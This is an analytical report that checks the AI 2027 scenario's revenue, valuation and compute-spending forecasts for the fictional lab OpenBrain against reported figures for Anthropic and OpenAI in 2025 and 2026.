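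Anthropic's run rate closely matches its recorded revenue. The run rate was $65 billion at the end of July and, by Ehsan's calculation, about $71 billion at the end of September. If August was halfway between, revenue for July through September comes to $17.0 billion, the same as in the filing (own calculation). Anthropic cautions that no outside party has verified the internal data behind the run rate, that holidays can affect it, and that it may include payments from customers later found to have broken the company's usage policies.

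Mixing up run rate and annual revenue has caused larger errors. In June 2026 Your AI Reference (2026) repeated a CNBC figure of $10 billion for Anthropic's 2025 revenue, more than double the later figure of nearly $4.6 billion. The $10 billion probably came from Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025, which was close to that amount. Quarterly figures support the lower number. Anthropic's revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the third. It was about $2 billion in the fourth, based on Sacra's breakdown of revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 (own calculation). That leaves about $0.3 billion for the first quarter, which is consistent with a run rate of a little over $1 billion at the time.

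KSL reported that Reuters' sources expected Anthropic's run rate to reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, and Muppidi, in *How Anthropic Could Hit $100 Billion in Annualized Revenue This Year*, discussed this as a possibility. Any report that Anthropic had passed $100 billion in September is wrong, because its run rate was about $71 billion at the end of that month and $81 billion at the end of October. Using $100 billion would have put the leading lab at 2.4 times OpenBrain's level in September instead of 1.7 times (own calculation).

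Leaks of quarterly revenue have been much more reliable. In August Fortune reported more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic's second quarter, and the filing gave $11.555 billion. In mid-October news outlets reported $16.8 billion for the third quarter, within 1% of the final number. Wheatley noted at the time that it was unclear whether this was gross or net, but the close match shows that it was on the same basis as the filing. A quarter has fixed start and end dates, and the company eventually has to report the revenue to the SEC, so there is less room for misunderstanding than with a run rate.

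### Slower growth after July

Anthropic's run rate grew by about a third every month from January through July. It then grew by 4.5% a month in August and September, less than half of OpenBrain's pace, and by 14% in October (own calculation, except for October's figure, which is Ehsan's). Growth averaged 7.6% a month over those three months. Anthropic's run rate was still far above OpenBrain's in October, but it had grown more slowly than OpenBrain's since July.

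Price cuts explain a small part of the slowdown. Nolan, citing the amended filing, reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% in the third quarter instead of 47% (own calculation), still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on competition. Anthropic's models had fared worse than its rivals' for a time. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, the stronger Claude Fable had data retention problems, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth. October's jump fits that expectation, though one 28-day period is weak evidence.

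OpenAI's figures fit the competition explanation. The Information attributed OpenAI's strong third quarter to demand for its newer models and business products. Its run rate then stayed at about $50 billion from September through November, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Anthropic's growth slowed while OpenAI's recovered, and then the reverse happened. Customers may be moving their spending to whichever lab has the better model at the time. If so, one lab's revenue can change by billions of dollars without much change in customers' total spending on AI, and the highest revenue at any lab will be less stable than in the scenario, where OpenBrain has a clear lead.

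Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. A prospectus has to list the risks to investors, and Mowshowitz considers most of the text in such documents repetitive boilerplate, so the warning is weak evidence of when growth will slow. It is almost certainly correct in the long run, since at the January-through-July growth rate, Anthropic's run rate would pass $2 trillion by the end of 2027 (own calculation).

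The scenario's next figure, $140 billion for OpenBrain in 2027, requires much slower growth than that. If Anthropic's run rate kept rising by 7.6% a month, the average since July, it would reach about $94 billion in December 2026, and the company would earn about $150 billion in 2027. At August and September's 4.5% a month, it would earn about $117 billion (own calculation). Both results use Anthropic's gross figures, and subtracting 8% for cloud partners would reduce the higher one to about $138 billion. Whether the leading lab reaches the scenario's 2027 figure therefore depends on whether growth in October or in the two months before it was more typical.

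### Other forecasts

Other forecasters expected less for 2025. Respondents to a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, underpredicted the leading labs' combined revenue at the end of that year by about half. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from about $7 billion to $29 billion in 2025, so a forecast of half the final total would still have meant revenue doubling in a year (own calculation). AI 2027's prediction of $18 billion for the leading lab was 10% below the actual figure. The questions differed, since a combined total also depends on how fast the smaller companies grow, and Anthropic's ninefold growth was harder to foresee than OpenAI's.

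FutureSearch's early median forecast for OpenAI, $41 billion, was also low, since OpenAI's run rate passed that level in the summer of 2026. FutureSearch's later forecast may turn out too high. OpenAI's run rate would have to grow about 26% in December, after two months without growth, to end 2026 at even $63 billion, the bottom of FutureSearch's range (own calculation).

The companies have also erred in both directions when forecasting their own revenue. Anthropic expected $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and took in 6% more, while OpenAI fell short of its projections in the autumn. Even AI 2027's original figure of $45 billion for 2026 was probably too low for the leading lab, though critics in 2025 thought the scenario's revenue path was too steep.

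## Company valuations in the scenario and in the market

The scenario's valuation path has been less accurate than its revenue path. In its grading post, the AI Futures Project puts OpenBrain's valuation at $500 billion in June 2025 and $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026. Anthropic, the most valuable lab with its own valuation, was worth $1.57 trillion or nearly $2.2 trillion on December 3, 2026, depending on the shares counted.

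Sources differ on OpenBrain's valuation in 2025 and 2026. According to a footnote in AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches $1 trillion over the course of 2025. Eli Lifland, commenting on the blog Second Thoughts in spring 2026, dated the same figure to April 2026. He also found that AI 2027 showed $3 trillion for December 2026, while the grading post gave $2.5 trillion. The panel on the scenario's website changes as the story advances, so the two figures may come from different points in late 2026, but this is a guess. By October 2027, the panel shows OpenBrain at $8 trillion.

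The table uses Lifland's date for the $1 trillion figure. Where a cell for Anthropic has two values, the lower is based on existing shares and the higher on all potential shares.

| Date | OpenBrain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | $300 billion | |
| June 2025 | $500 billion | | |
| October 2025 | | $500 billion | |
| February 2026 | | | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | | $852 billion | |
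| April 2026 | $1 trillion | | |
| July 2026 | | $852 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | | $1.25 trillion | $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion |
| December 3, 2026 | | | $1.57 trillion or nearly $2.2 trillion |
| End of 2026 | $2.5 trillion or $3 trillion | | |

OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months after OpenBrain does in the scenario. No lab was officially valued at $1 trillion until November 2026, which was seven months after OpenBrain reaches that value by Lifland's date and about eleven months after by the footnote's date.

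### Prices between funding rounds

The delay arises partly because private companies' official prices change only at funding rounds. In a note for the data firm PitchBook titled *OpenAI*, Rolfes (2026) calls private valuations "administered prices" because nobody has to find enough buyers for the whole company at that price.

Trader Insights Media, a newsletter citing Bloomberg, reported that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and that by mid-April the company had turned down offers valuing it at more than $800 billion. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion by then, so the February valuation was about 13 times that figure and the offers were about 27 times (own calculation).

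The AI Futures Project graded valuation as well behind the scenario's pace in February, but by spring Lifland considered it about on trend. Prices on secondary markets, where investors trade stakes in private companies with one another, had gone slightly above $1 trillion for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader of Second Thoughts disagreed with Lifland about using these prices and trusted only official figures.

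The rejected offers and the later price of $965 billion support Lifland's view in Anthropic's case, but OpenAI's secondary price looks too high. According to Rolfes, advisers reportedly told OpenAI's management in June that it could list its shares in 2026 for less than $1 trillion or wait until 2027 to try for $1 trillion.

### OpenAI waits and Anthropic lists

OpenAI filed confidentially on June 8 for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* notes that Anthropic had filed a week earlier and that by late June OpenAI was leaning toward going public in 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly refused to accept a valuation below $1 trillion. Rolfes infers that investors would not have paid that much at the time, but concedes that waiting could still be sensible because OpenAI could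 first show a year of stronger sales to businesses.

OpenAI then raised money privately. In September, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early talks at $1.2 trillion or more. A month later, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion and that sources saw the round as a bridge to an IPO. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that investors paid in $11 billion on November 6 and that up to $9 billion more could follow. The new valuation was 47% above March's, although OpenAI's run rate had doubled since the spring (own calculation).

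Anthropic became the first major AI lab to complete an IPO, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) noted. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its planned range of $70 to $78, which The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) took as a sign of strong demand. The IPO and a private sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia raised a total of $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

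Press reports of Anthropic's market value are hard to compare because they use two different share counts. Newspapers valued the company at $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share. The shares closed their first day 17% higher, at $97, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the company's value at only $1.3 trillion. Dividing value by share price gives about 18 billion shares at the offer price and 13 billion at the close (own calculation).

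The two valuations for December 3 differ for the same reason. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), from a Chinese business newspaper, gives $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share, which implies about 13 billion shares. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gives nearly $2.2 trillion at $121.50, which implies about 18 billion, and says its figure includes all potential shares. These usually include shares that employees can still acquire through options or stock awards.

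The share count also affected how the press judged the offering. Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, reported a target of up to $1.02 trillion, well short of the $1.5 trillion discussed earlier. For the same range of share prices, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, gave a figure nearly 40% higher. If the earlier $1.5 trillion included all potential shares, the target was only slightly below it, and the final price closed the gap.

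Funding rounds normally price a company on all potential shares, so the higher count is the better match for OpenAI's $1.25 trillion. Stock-market rankings normally count only existing shares. AI 2027 does not specify a method, but it implies that OpenBrain is listed by late 2026, since OpenBrain leads a 30% rise in the stock market that year.

If OpenBrain's valuation grows steadily from $1 trillion in mid-April 2026 to $2.5 trillion at the end of the year, it is about $2.3 trillion on December 3 (own calculation). Anthropic's valuation on that date was slightly below this on the higher count and about 30% below it on the lower one. If OpenBrain instead reaches $3 trillion at the end of the year, Anthropic was 18% and 41% below it. Either way, Anthropic was one of the world's most valuable companies, as the scenario predicted for the leading lab. ABC Bourse ranked it seventh among listed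 companies the day after its debut.

### Valuation relative to revenue

Anthropic's revenue was far above the scenario's path, so a valuation below the path means investors paid much less per dollar of revenue than in the scenario. The table divides each valuation by the latest run rate available at the time. Anthropic's figures for November and December count all potential shares and use its October 31 run rate.

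| Company and date | Valuation | Run rate | Valuation divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, April 2026 | $1 trillion | $24 billion | 42 |
| OpenBrain, end of 2026 | $2.5 trillion | $55 billion | 45 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November 18, 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |
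| Anthropic, December 3, 2026 | $2.2 trillion | $81 billion | 27 |

The July multiples are from Rolfes, and the others were calculated for this report. Counting only existing shares would lower Anthropic's last two multiples to 14 and 19.

OpenBrain's multiple hardly changes and is still 42 in October 2027, when the panel shows revenue of $191 billion a year. OpenAI's own multiple was about 43 in early 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion and a run rate of about $7 billion (own calculation). The scenario's valuations therefore look much like its revenue forecast multiplied by the price investors were paying per dollar of revenue when the authors wrote it, though the authors may have arrived at the valuations differently. At 45 times revenue, Anthropic would have been worth $3.7 trillion based on its October run rate.

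Investors did pay more than 45 times revenue for one lab in 2026. Rolfes puts xAI, by then part of SpaceX, at 78 times revenue, but its annualized revenue was only $3.2 billion. A small company can grow enough to justify such a multiple much more easily than one that already has $50 billion in annual revenue.

A simple model shows how strongly the multiple depends on expected growth. Suppose that a mature AI company sells for 15 times revenue, which is Rolfes's figure for a mature platform, and that investors want a return of 15% a year. If revenue multiplies by *g* each year for *T* years before the company matures, its value today as a multiple of current revenue is

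15 × (*g* / 1.15)^*T*.

If revenue triples every year, as it roughly does in the scenario, a multiple of 45 corresponds to about 14 months of such growth and a multiple of 25 to about 6 months (own calculation). This suggests that investors who disagree about only eight months of rapid growth can put very different prices on the same company. The model leaves out the new shares a lab has to sell to pay for chips, which reduce the value of existing shares.

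### Reasons for the lower multiples

The concerns reported around Anthropic's IPO were mostly about costs. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), investors worried about high spending, debt, regulation and whether AI companies could turn growth into profit. Sorace also described Wall Street as reassessing the cost of AI. Rolfes cites OpenAI projections that its cash burn will rise from about $27 billion in 2026 to $63 billion in 2027. Two labs with the same revenue can have very different valuations if one needs far more outside money to keep growing.

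The claim that investors expected growth to slow is an inference, but it is well supported. Anthropic had warned that its growth would slow, and OpenAI's revenue target for 2030 implied much slower growth than OpenBrain's. Investors who believed this guidance had no reason to pay OpenBrain's multiple for either company.

Competition probably affects the multiple too. Anthropic lists its rivalry with OpenAI among its risks, though no source directly links the rivalry to the multiple. OpenBrain's investors can expect it to keep most of the market for a while because of its lead, whereas the real labs were nearly level. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $3.4 trillion in early December, more than either figure for OpenBrain at the end of 2026 (own calculation). This is consistent with investors valuing the industry highly but not knowing which lab would win. It is weak evidence that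 the whole industry was ahead of the scenario, because OpenBrain's rivals would also be worth something.

Rolfes attributes most of the July gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's multiples to net versus gross accounting. To adjust for this, Rolfes deducts 30% from Anthropic's revenue, which would raise its multiple from 21 to 29. Deducting the later figure for Anthropic's fees, about 8% of revenue, would raise it only to 22 (own calculation). The accounting difference therefore explains little of the gap unless OpenAI leaves out sales through partners altogether. Both companies' multiples were well below 45 with either deduction.

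### Expectations and market swings

Valuation reflects expectations, so it could in principle be an earlier sign of an AI takeoff than revenue. Investors who expected a takeoff would bid up the leading lab before its sales rose, but only if they also expected its shareholders to keep the profits. An investor could believe every technical prediction in AI 2027 and still avoid OpenBrain for fear that rivals would catch up or the government would take control. A stock-market boom could also raise a lab's valuation without any change in its technology.

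Anthropic's share price swung widely in its first two weeks of trading. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at about $97, as US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By November 24 they had fallen to roughly $82, and on December 3 they reached $121.50.

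Some of the reported influences had little to do with AI progress. ABC Bourse mentions that share sales of about $280 million each by chief executive Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had put investors off. It also cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds required to hold every company in the Nasdaq 100 could buy $12.7 billion of Anthropic shares if it joined the index on December 11.

Between November 24 and December 3, Anthropic's value, counting all potential shares, rose by about $700 billion, from 59% to 88% of the scenario's $2.5 trillion (own calculation). Nine days is far too short for its revenue or models to have changed by a comparable amount.

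## What the leading lab spends on compute

Investors' concerns about cost are largely about compute, Anthropic's largest operating expense. Dean derived OpenBrain's spending over time from estimates of how much computing power the leading lab would have and how quickly computing power would get cheaper.

The world's AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year in the forecast, and the leading lab's share of it grows 1.5-fold. The lab's own computing power therefore grows 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold a year. Each dollar also buys about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, so spending grows more slowly:

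3.4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.4.

One sentence in the supplement divides by 1.5 instead, but that would give 2.3, and Dean uses 1.4 everywhere else.

The 1.4-fold yearly improvement in computation per dollar comes from the prices of Nvidia's chips. Computation per dollar doubled in the 16 months between the A100 and the H100, which Dean considers unusually fast. The next chip, the B200, does 2.5 times the work of an H100 for 1.3 times the price, which is an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year. Dean expects only a 1.2-fold improvement in 2027, because AI companies will be bidding against one another for chips. Two years at 1.5 and one at 1.2 average 1.4 (own calculation).

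Dean starts from a New York Times report that OpenAI expected computing costs of $5.4 billion in 2024. To estimate earlier growth, Dean uses 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 for roughly $100 million. If that was 20–40% of the year's compute spending, the total was $250 million to $500 million, and spending had grown 11- to 22-fold by 2024. Dean gives this as a yearly rate, but it covers two years, so spending grew 3.3- to 4.6-fold a year (own calculation). The correction makes the forecast more plausible, because 2.4-fold growth is a moderate slowdown from the corrected rate but would be a drastic one from 11- to 22-fold.

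### Two cost series

The supplement contains two different series for the lab's compute spending, one in a table about how the lab uses its chips and the other in the financial table, next to OpenBrain's revenue. The second column below applies 2.4-fold growth to the $5.4 billion (own calculation).

| Year | Derivation | Usage table | Financial table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion | $6 billion |
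| 2025 | $13 billion | $12.5 billion | $16 billion |
| 2026 | $31 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 2027 | $75 billion | $120 billion | $100 billion |

Spending in the usage table stays close to the derivation through 2026, then quadruples in 2027. The table lists 2027 by quarter, with spending rising from $20 billion in the first quarter to $45 billion in the last. The lab's average computing power grows only 2.7-fold, so the cost of using one H100-equivalent for a year rises from $7,500 to about $11,200 (own calculation). This contradicts Dean's assumption that computation keeps getting cheaper, though more slowly.

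In the financial table, the same cost falls from $10,000 to $9,300 (own calculation). Growth in the table also slows slightly after the first year, as Dean says it should, because more labs will have chips they designed themselves. The financial table is therefore the better series to compare with real spending, and it also matches the website's panel.

### Reported spending in 2025 and 2026

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
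|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | $16 billion | $40 billion |
| OpenAI | $16 billion | about $50 billion (planned) |
| Anthropic | about $6.5 billion (own calculation) | $18.8 billion through September, and roughly $29 billion to $36 billion for the year (own estimate) |

OpenAI's cloud compute bill for 2025 was $16 billion, the same as OpenBrain's in the scenario, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The figures for OpenAI also support the assumption about chip prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. Spending rose about threefold from the $5.4 billion expected for 2024, so each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing power as the year before (own calculation).

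Greg Brockman testified in the spring that planned compute spending for 2026 was $50 billion. That is roughly triple the 2025 figure and 25% more than OpenBrain spends, though actual spending could be higher or lower than planned.

OpenAI's $16 billion covers compute for research, training and serving customers. It probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI receives part of the revenue from these customers but does not control the chips. Epoch AI estimates that counting them would raise OpenAI's computing power by around 25%, and by 50% at most. The $50 billion presumably has the same scope, because Epoch AI compares the two figures directly.

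OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 are a rough check on the $16 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. That is about $17 billion, but some of it may have been for things other than compute, and OpenAI also rents chips from other companies.

Anthropic's filing records $9.863 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense for the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts this at close to $40 billion annualized, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The category covers both research and serving customers, and a quarter's expense can differ from the cash paid that quarter.

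OpenBrain's $40 billion for 2026 is a calendar-year total, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's annualized $40 billion. With steady growth over the year, OpenBrain would spend about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, which puts Anthropic 9% behind. Anthropic was much further behind in the first half of the year, when its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and OpenBrain would spend $15.5 billion (own calculation).

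To reach $40 billion for the year, Anthropic would have to spend $21.2 billion in the fourth quarter, more than twice what it spent in the third. The lower end of the estimate in the table assumes spending stays at the third quarter's level. The upper end uses the $70.7 billion in commitments that EconoTimes reports as due in the year after September 30, divided evenly among the four quarters.

The company with the most revenue in 2026 is therefore spending less on compute than OpenBrain, while OpenAI, which has less revenue, is spending more. In the scenario, one company leads in both revenue and compute spending. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending is also growing faster than the 2.5-fold a year in Dean's financial table. You's figures for this growth are about threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. If OpenAI tripled its spending again, it would spend $150 billion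 in 2027, 50% more than OpenBrain (own calculation).

Part of the increase in Anthropic's compute spending went to higher prices. According to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, just over half of its compute expense. Epoch AI noted in May that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026. Dean's assumption is about the price of new chips relative to their performance, so it could still hold while rents for existing chips rise. But a lab that needs more capacity immediately has to pay those rents, so the increase in its spending overstates how much computing power it has gained.

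### Customers, investors and lenders

Dividing revenue by compute spending shows how much of that spending a lab's revenue could cover. Anthropic also uses this ratio, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company is focused on improving it. All the ratios below were calculated for this report except Anthropic's for the second and third quarters. OpenAI's ratio for 2026 uses the earlier estimate of $35 billion in revenue.

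| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, 2025 | $14 billion | $16 billion | 0.9 |
| OpenBrain, 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | 1.1 |
| OpenBrain, 2027 | $140 billion | $100 billion | 1.4 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $16 billion | 0.8 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $35 billion | about $50 billion | 0.7 |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.4 |
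| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.7 |

In Dean's table, OpenBrain's revenue first exceeds its compute costs in 2026. If 2026 revenue were instead the $35 billion shown in the website's current panel, it would be only 0.9 times compute costs, and revenue would not exceed those costs until 2027.

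In the third quarter, Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending was 1.7, already above OpenBrain's for 2027. Anthropic's revenue includes the share that cloud partners keep, and subtracting 8% for this lowers the ratio to 1.6. OpenAI's ratio is probably lower in 2026 than in 2025. Using the August run rate from You and Bye instead of the year's revenue would give a 2026 ratio of 0.8, which is too high.

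A lab with a ratio above 1 can still lose money, because it also has to pay for staff and other expenses. Anthropic's total operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, and Nolan reports an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The expenses included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion (own calculation).

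Customers are nonetheless paying for Anthropic's current compute. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz noted in October that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. Most of the investors' money is therefore available for later growth.

OpenAI depends much more on investors. It had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. In 2026 its revenue would cover about 70% of its planned compute spending even if it had no other costs, leaving at least $15 billion for investors to pay (own calculation). OpenBrain's dependence on investors is between that of the two companies. Its revenue falls short of its compute costs by $4.8 billion over 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined (own calculation), much less than OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 alone.

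OpenBrain would still need outside money for its own data centers. Dean expects it to spend about $90 billion on them by the end of 2027, but its revenue exceeds its compute costs by only $45 billion over 2026 and 2027, before salaries (own calculation). Unless the compute costs already include the data centers, outsiders would have to supply at least half of the money.

Lenders can supply the money for compute, as Anthropic's expansion shows. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and chips for Anthropic. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for the chips to a company set up for this deal. That company buys Google's AI chips (TPUs), leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, which profits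 when more TPUs go into use, covers part of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Lenders who are to be repaid first and have Broadcom's support accepted 5.75% interest on most of this debt. Other lenders, who are to be repaid later and lack that support, wanted 8.5%. Anthropic had announced the expansion in November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion, and the lenders committed much of the money before its revenue jumped in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The deal answers a doubt about financing that critics of the scenario raised in 2025, at least for a lab with fast-growing sales and suppliers willing to take on some of the risk. It is weaker evidence of what lenders would do if growth stalled.

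Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic while also selling it compute and using its models. When Anthropic spends Google's investment on Google's cloud, the money pays for Anthropic's compute and adds to Google's sales.

### Serving customers and doing research

The same spending can support very different amounts of research, depending on how many chips a lab needs to serve its customers. Dean expects the leading lab to divide its computing power as follows. The last column covers the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

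| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data with AI | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AIs as researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

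The lab uses about 2 million H100-equivalents to serve customers in late 2027, up from 1.1 million in 2026 (own calculation). Customers get a smaller share of the lab's chips than before, but the total grows more than enough to offset this. The share for experiments rises most, because by then chips limit the research more than labor does.

Dean calls this part of the supplement "a best guess not an informed forecast". The starting share of compute for customers relies on a February 2024 tweet in which Sam Altman said OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day. Dean assumed the amount tripled by the middle of the year and then quadrupled with the release of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write much more text per question. The result was roughly what 75,000 H100s, about 30% of OpenAI's chips, could produce. Several numbers in this check are guesses, so it shows only that 30% was plausible.

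Later evidence suggests that serving customers takes a larger share of compute than AI 2027 assumes. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after using more of it for research in 2024. If the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models added another 25% to OpenAI's compute, the share for customers would be about 60% (own calculation). In the scenario, OpenBrain's share for customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

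Customers may have used even more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Where's Your Ed At's *Am I meant to be impressed*, from a newsletter critical of the AI industry, reports that OpenAI spent $3.648 billion on running its models on Microsoft's cloud in the third quarter of 2025 and estimates about $4.6 billion for the fourth. The two quarters total $8.2 billion, slightly more than half of the $16 billion bill for the year (own calculation). Since this leaves out the first half of the year, either customers used well over half of OpenAI's compute or the full bill was larger than $16 billion.

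If OpenAI still uses half of its compute for research in 2026, it will spend about $25 billion on research compute. OpenBrain spends about $28 billion, or 70% of its $40 billion total (own calculation). OpenAI would then be slightly behind the scenario in the kind of spending that speeds up AI development, even though its total compute spending is 25% higher.

OpenBrain can devote so much compute to research because it earns more than OpenAI per dollar of compute used to serve customers. In 2025 it has $14 billion in revenue from about $4.8 billion of that compute, or $2.90 per dollar, while OpenAI earned about $1.60 per dollar if it split its compute spending evenly between research and serving customers (own calculation). OpenAI also serves a very large number of people who pay nothing. Agents could lower revenue per dollar further, since Anthropic says its agents need more compute than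 its other products, though customers also pay more for them.

There is less evidence about how much compute labs use to run AIs as researchers. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents by what it would cost an outside customer. In the scenario, compute for running AIs as researchers grows about fivefold between 2025 and 2026. At the pace Emberson found, fivefold growth would take about ten weeks (own calculation). But coding-agent use may have started from a tiny amount, and Emberson's finding does not show what share of OpenAI's chips it takes up. Public information on this may improve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report three things, including how they allocate compute, and the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor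 its own figures.

The size of training runs is the hardest part of the compute forecast to check. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations by February 2026, about four times as many as its previous model, and Agent-2 with 2 × 10^28 by March 2027. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found no training run that was clearly larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February of that year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs have historically grown four- to fivefold a year, in line with the scenario, but it has little data on closed models since early 2025. Labs have enough chips for larger runs, so they may be choosing to use them differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other research instead of final training runs, whereas Dean's split for that year gives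 training runs ten times as much compute as experiments. Some of this gap may come from different definitions, but a lab that uses most of its research compute for experiments could match OpenBrain's spending without training a model as large as Agent-1.

### Commitments for later years

The largest compute figures in the news are commitments to buy or lease capacity in future years. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is more than 22 times what OpenBrain spends in 2026, but Anthropic will pay it over almost two decades. Of that total, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, and EconoTimes reports that nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

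Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud. Forlini describes deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, and five-year leases worth $125.2 billion for a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners in the program find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity directly rather than through a cloud company. Anthropic expects the program to replace some of the short-term compute that raised its costs in the third quarter.

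Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ widely, probably mostly because they include different things. Forlini added up $542 billion to $567 billion from the October filing, which left the overall total blank. A week later Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that this figure leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

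OpenAI's total is even less certain. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year (own calculation). In September 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave figures of $750 billion for OpenAI and $517 billion for Anthropic. The two OpenAI figures may cover different periods or different kinds of deals. Until the company publishes its accounts, neither is a good guide to what it will spend in a given year.

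A lab may also spend less than the headline amount of a commitment. Suppliers may deliver late, some of Anthropic's leases have not begun, and the parties can renegotiate if their plans change. Some of Anthropic's other contracts are harder to escape because they are "take-or-pay", which means that it owes a minimum amount even if it uses less capacity. Such contracts protect a lab against shortages and high short-term prices, but they also make a slowdown in sales a serious financial problem, because the lab must still pay the minimum.

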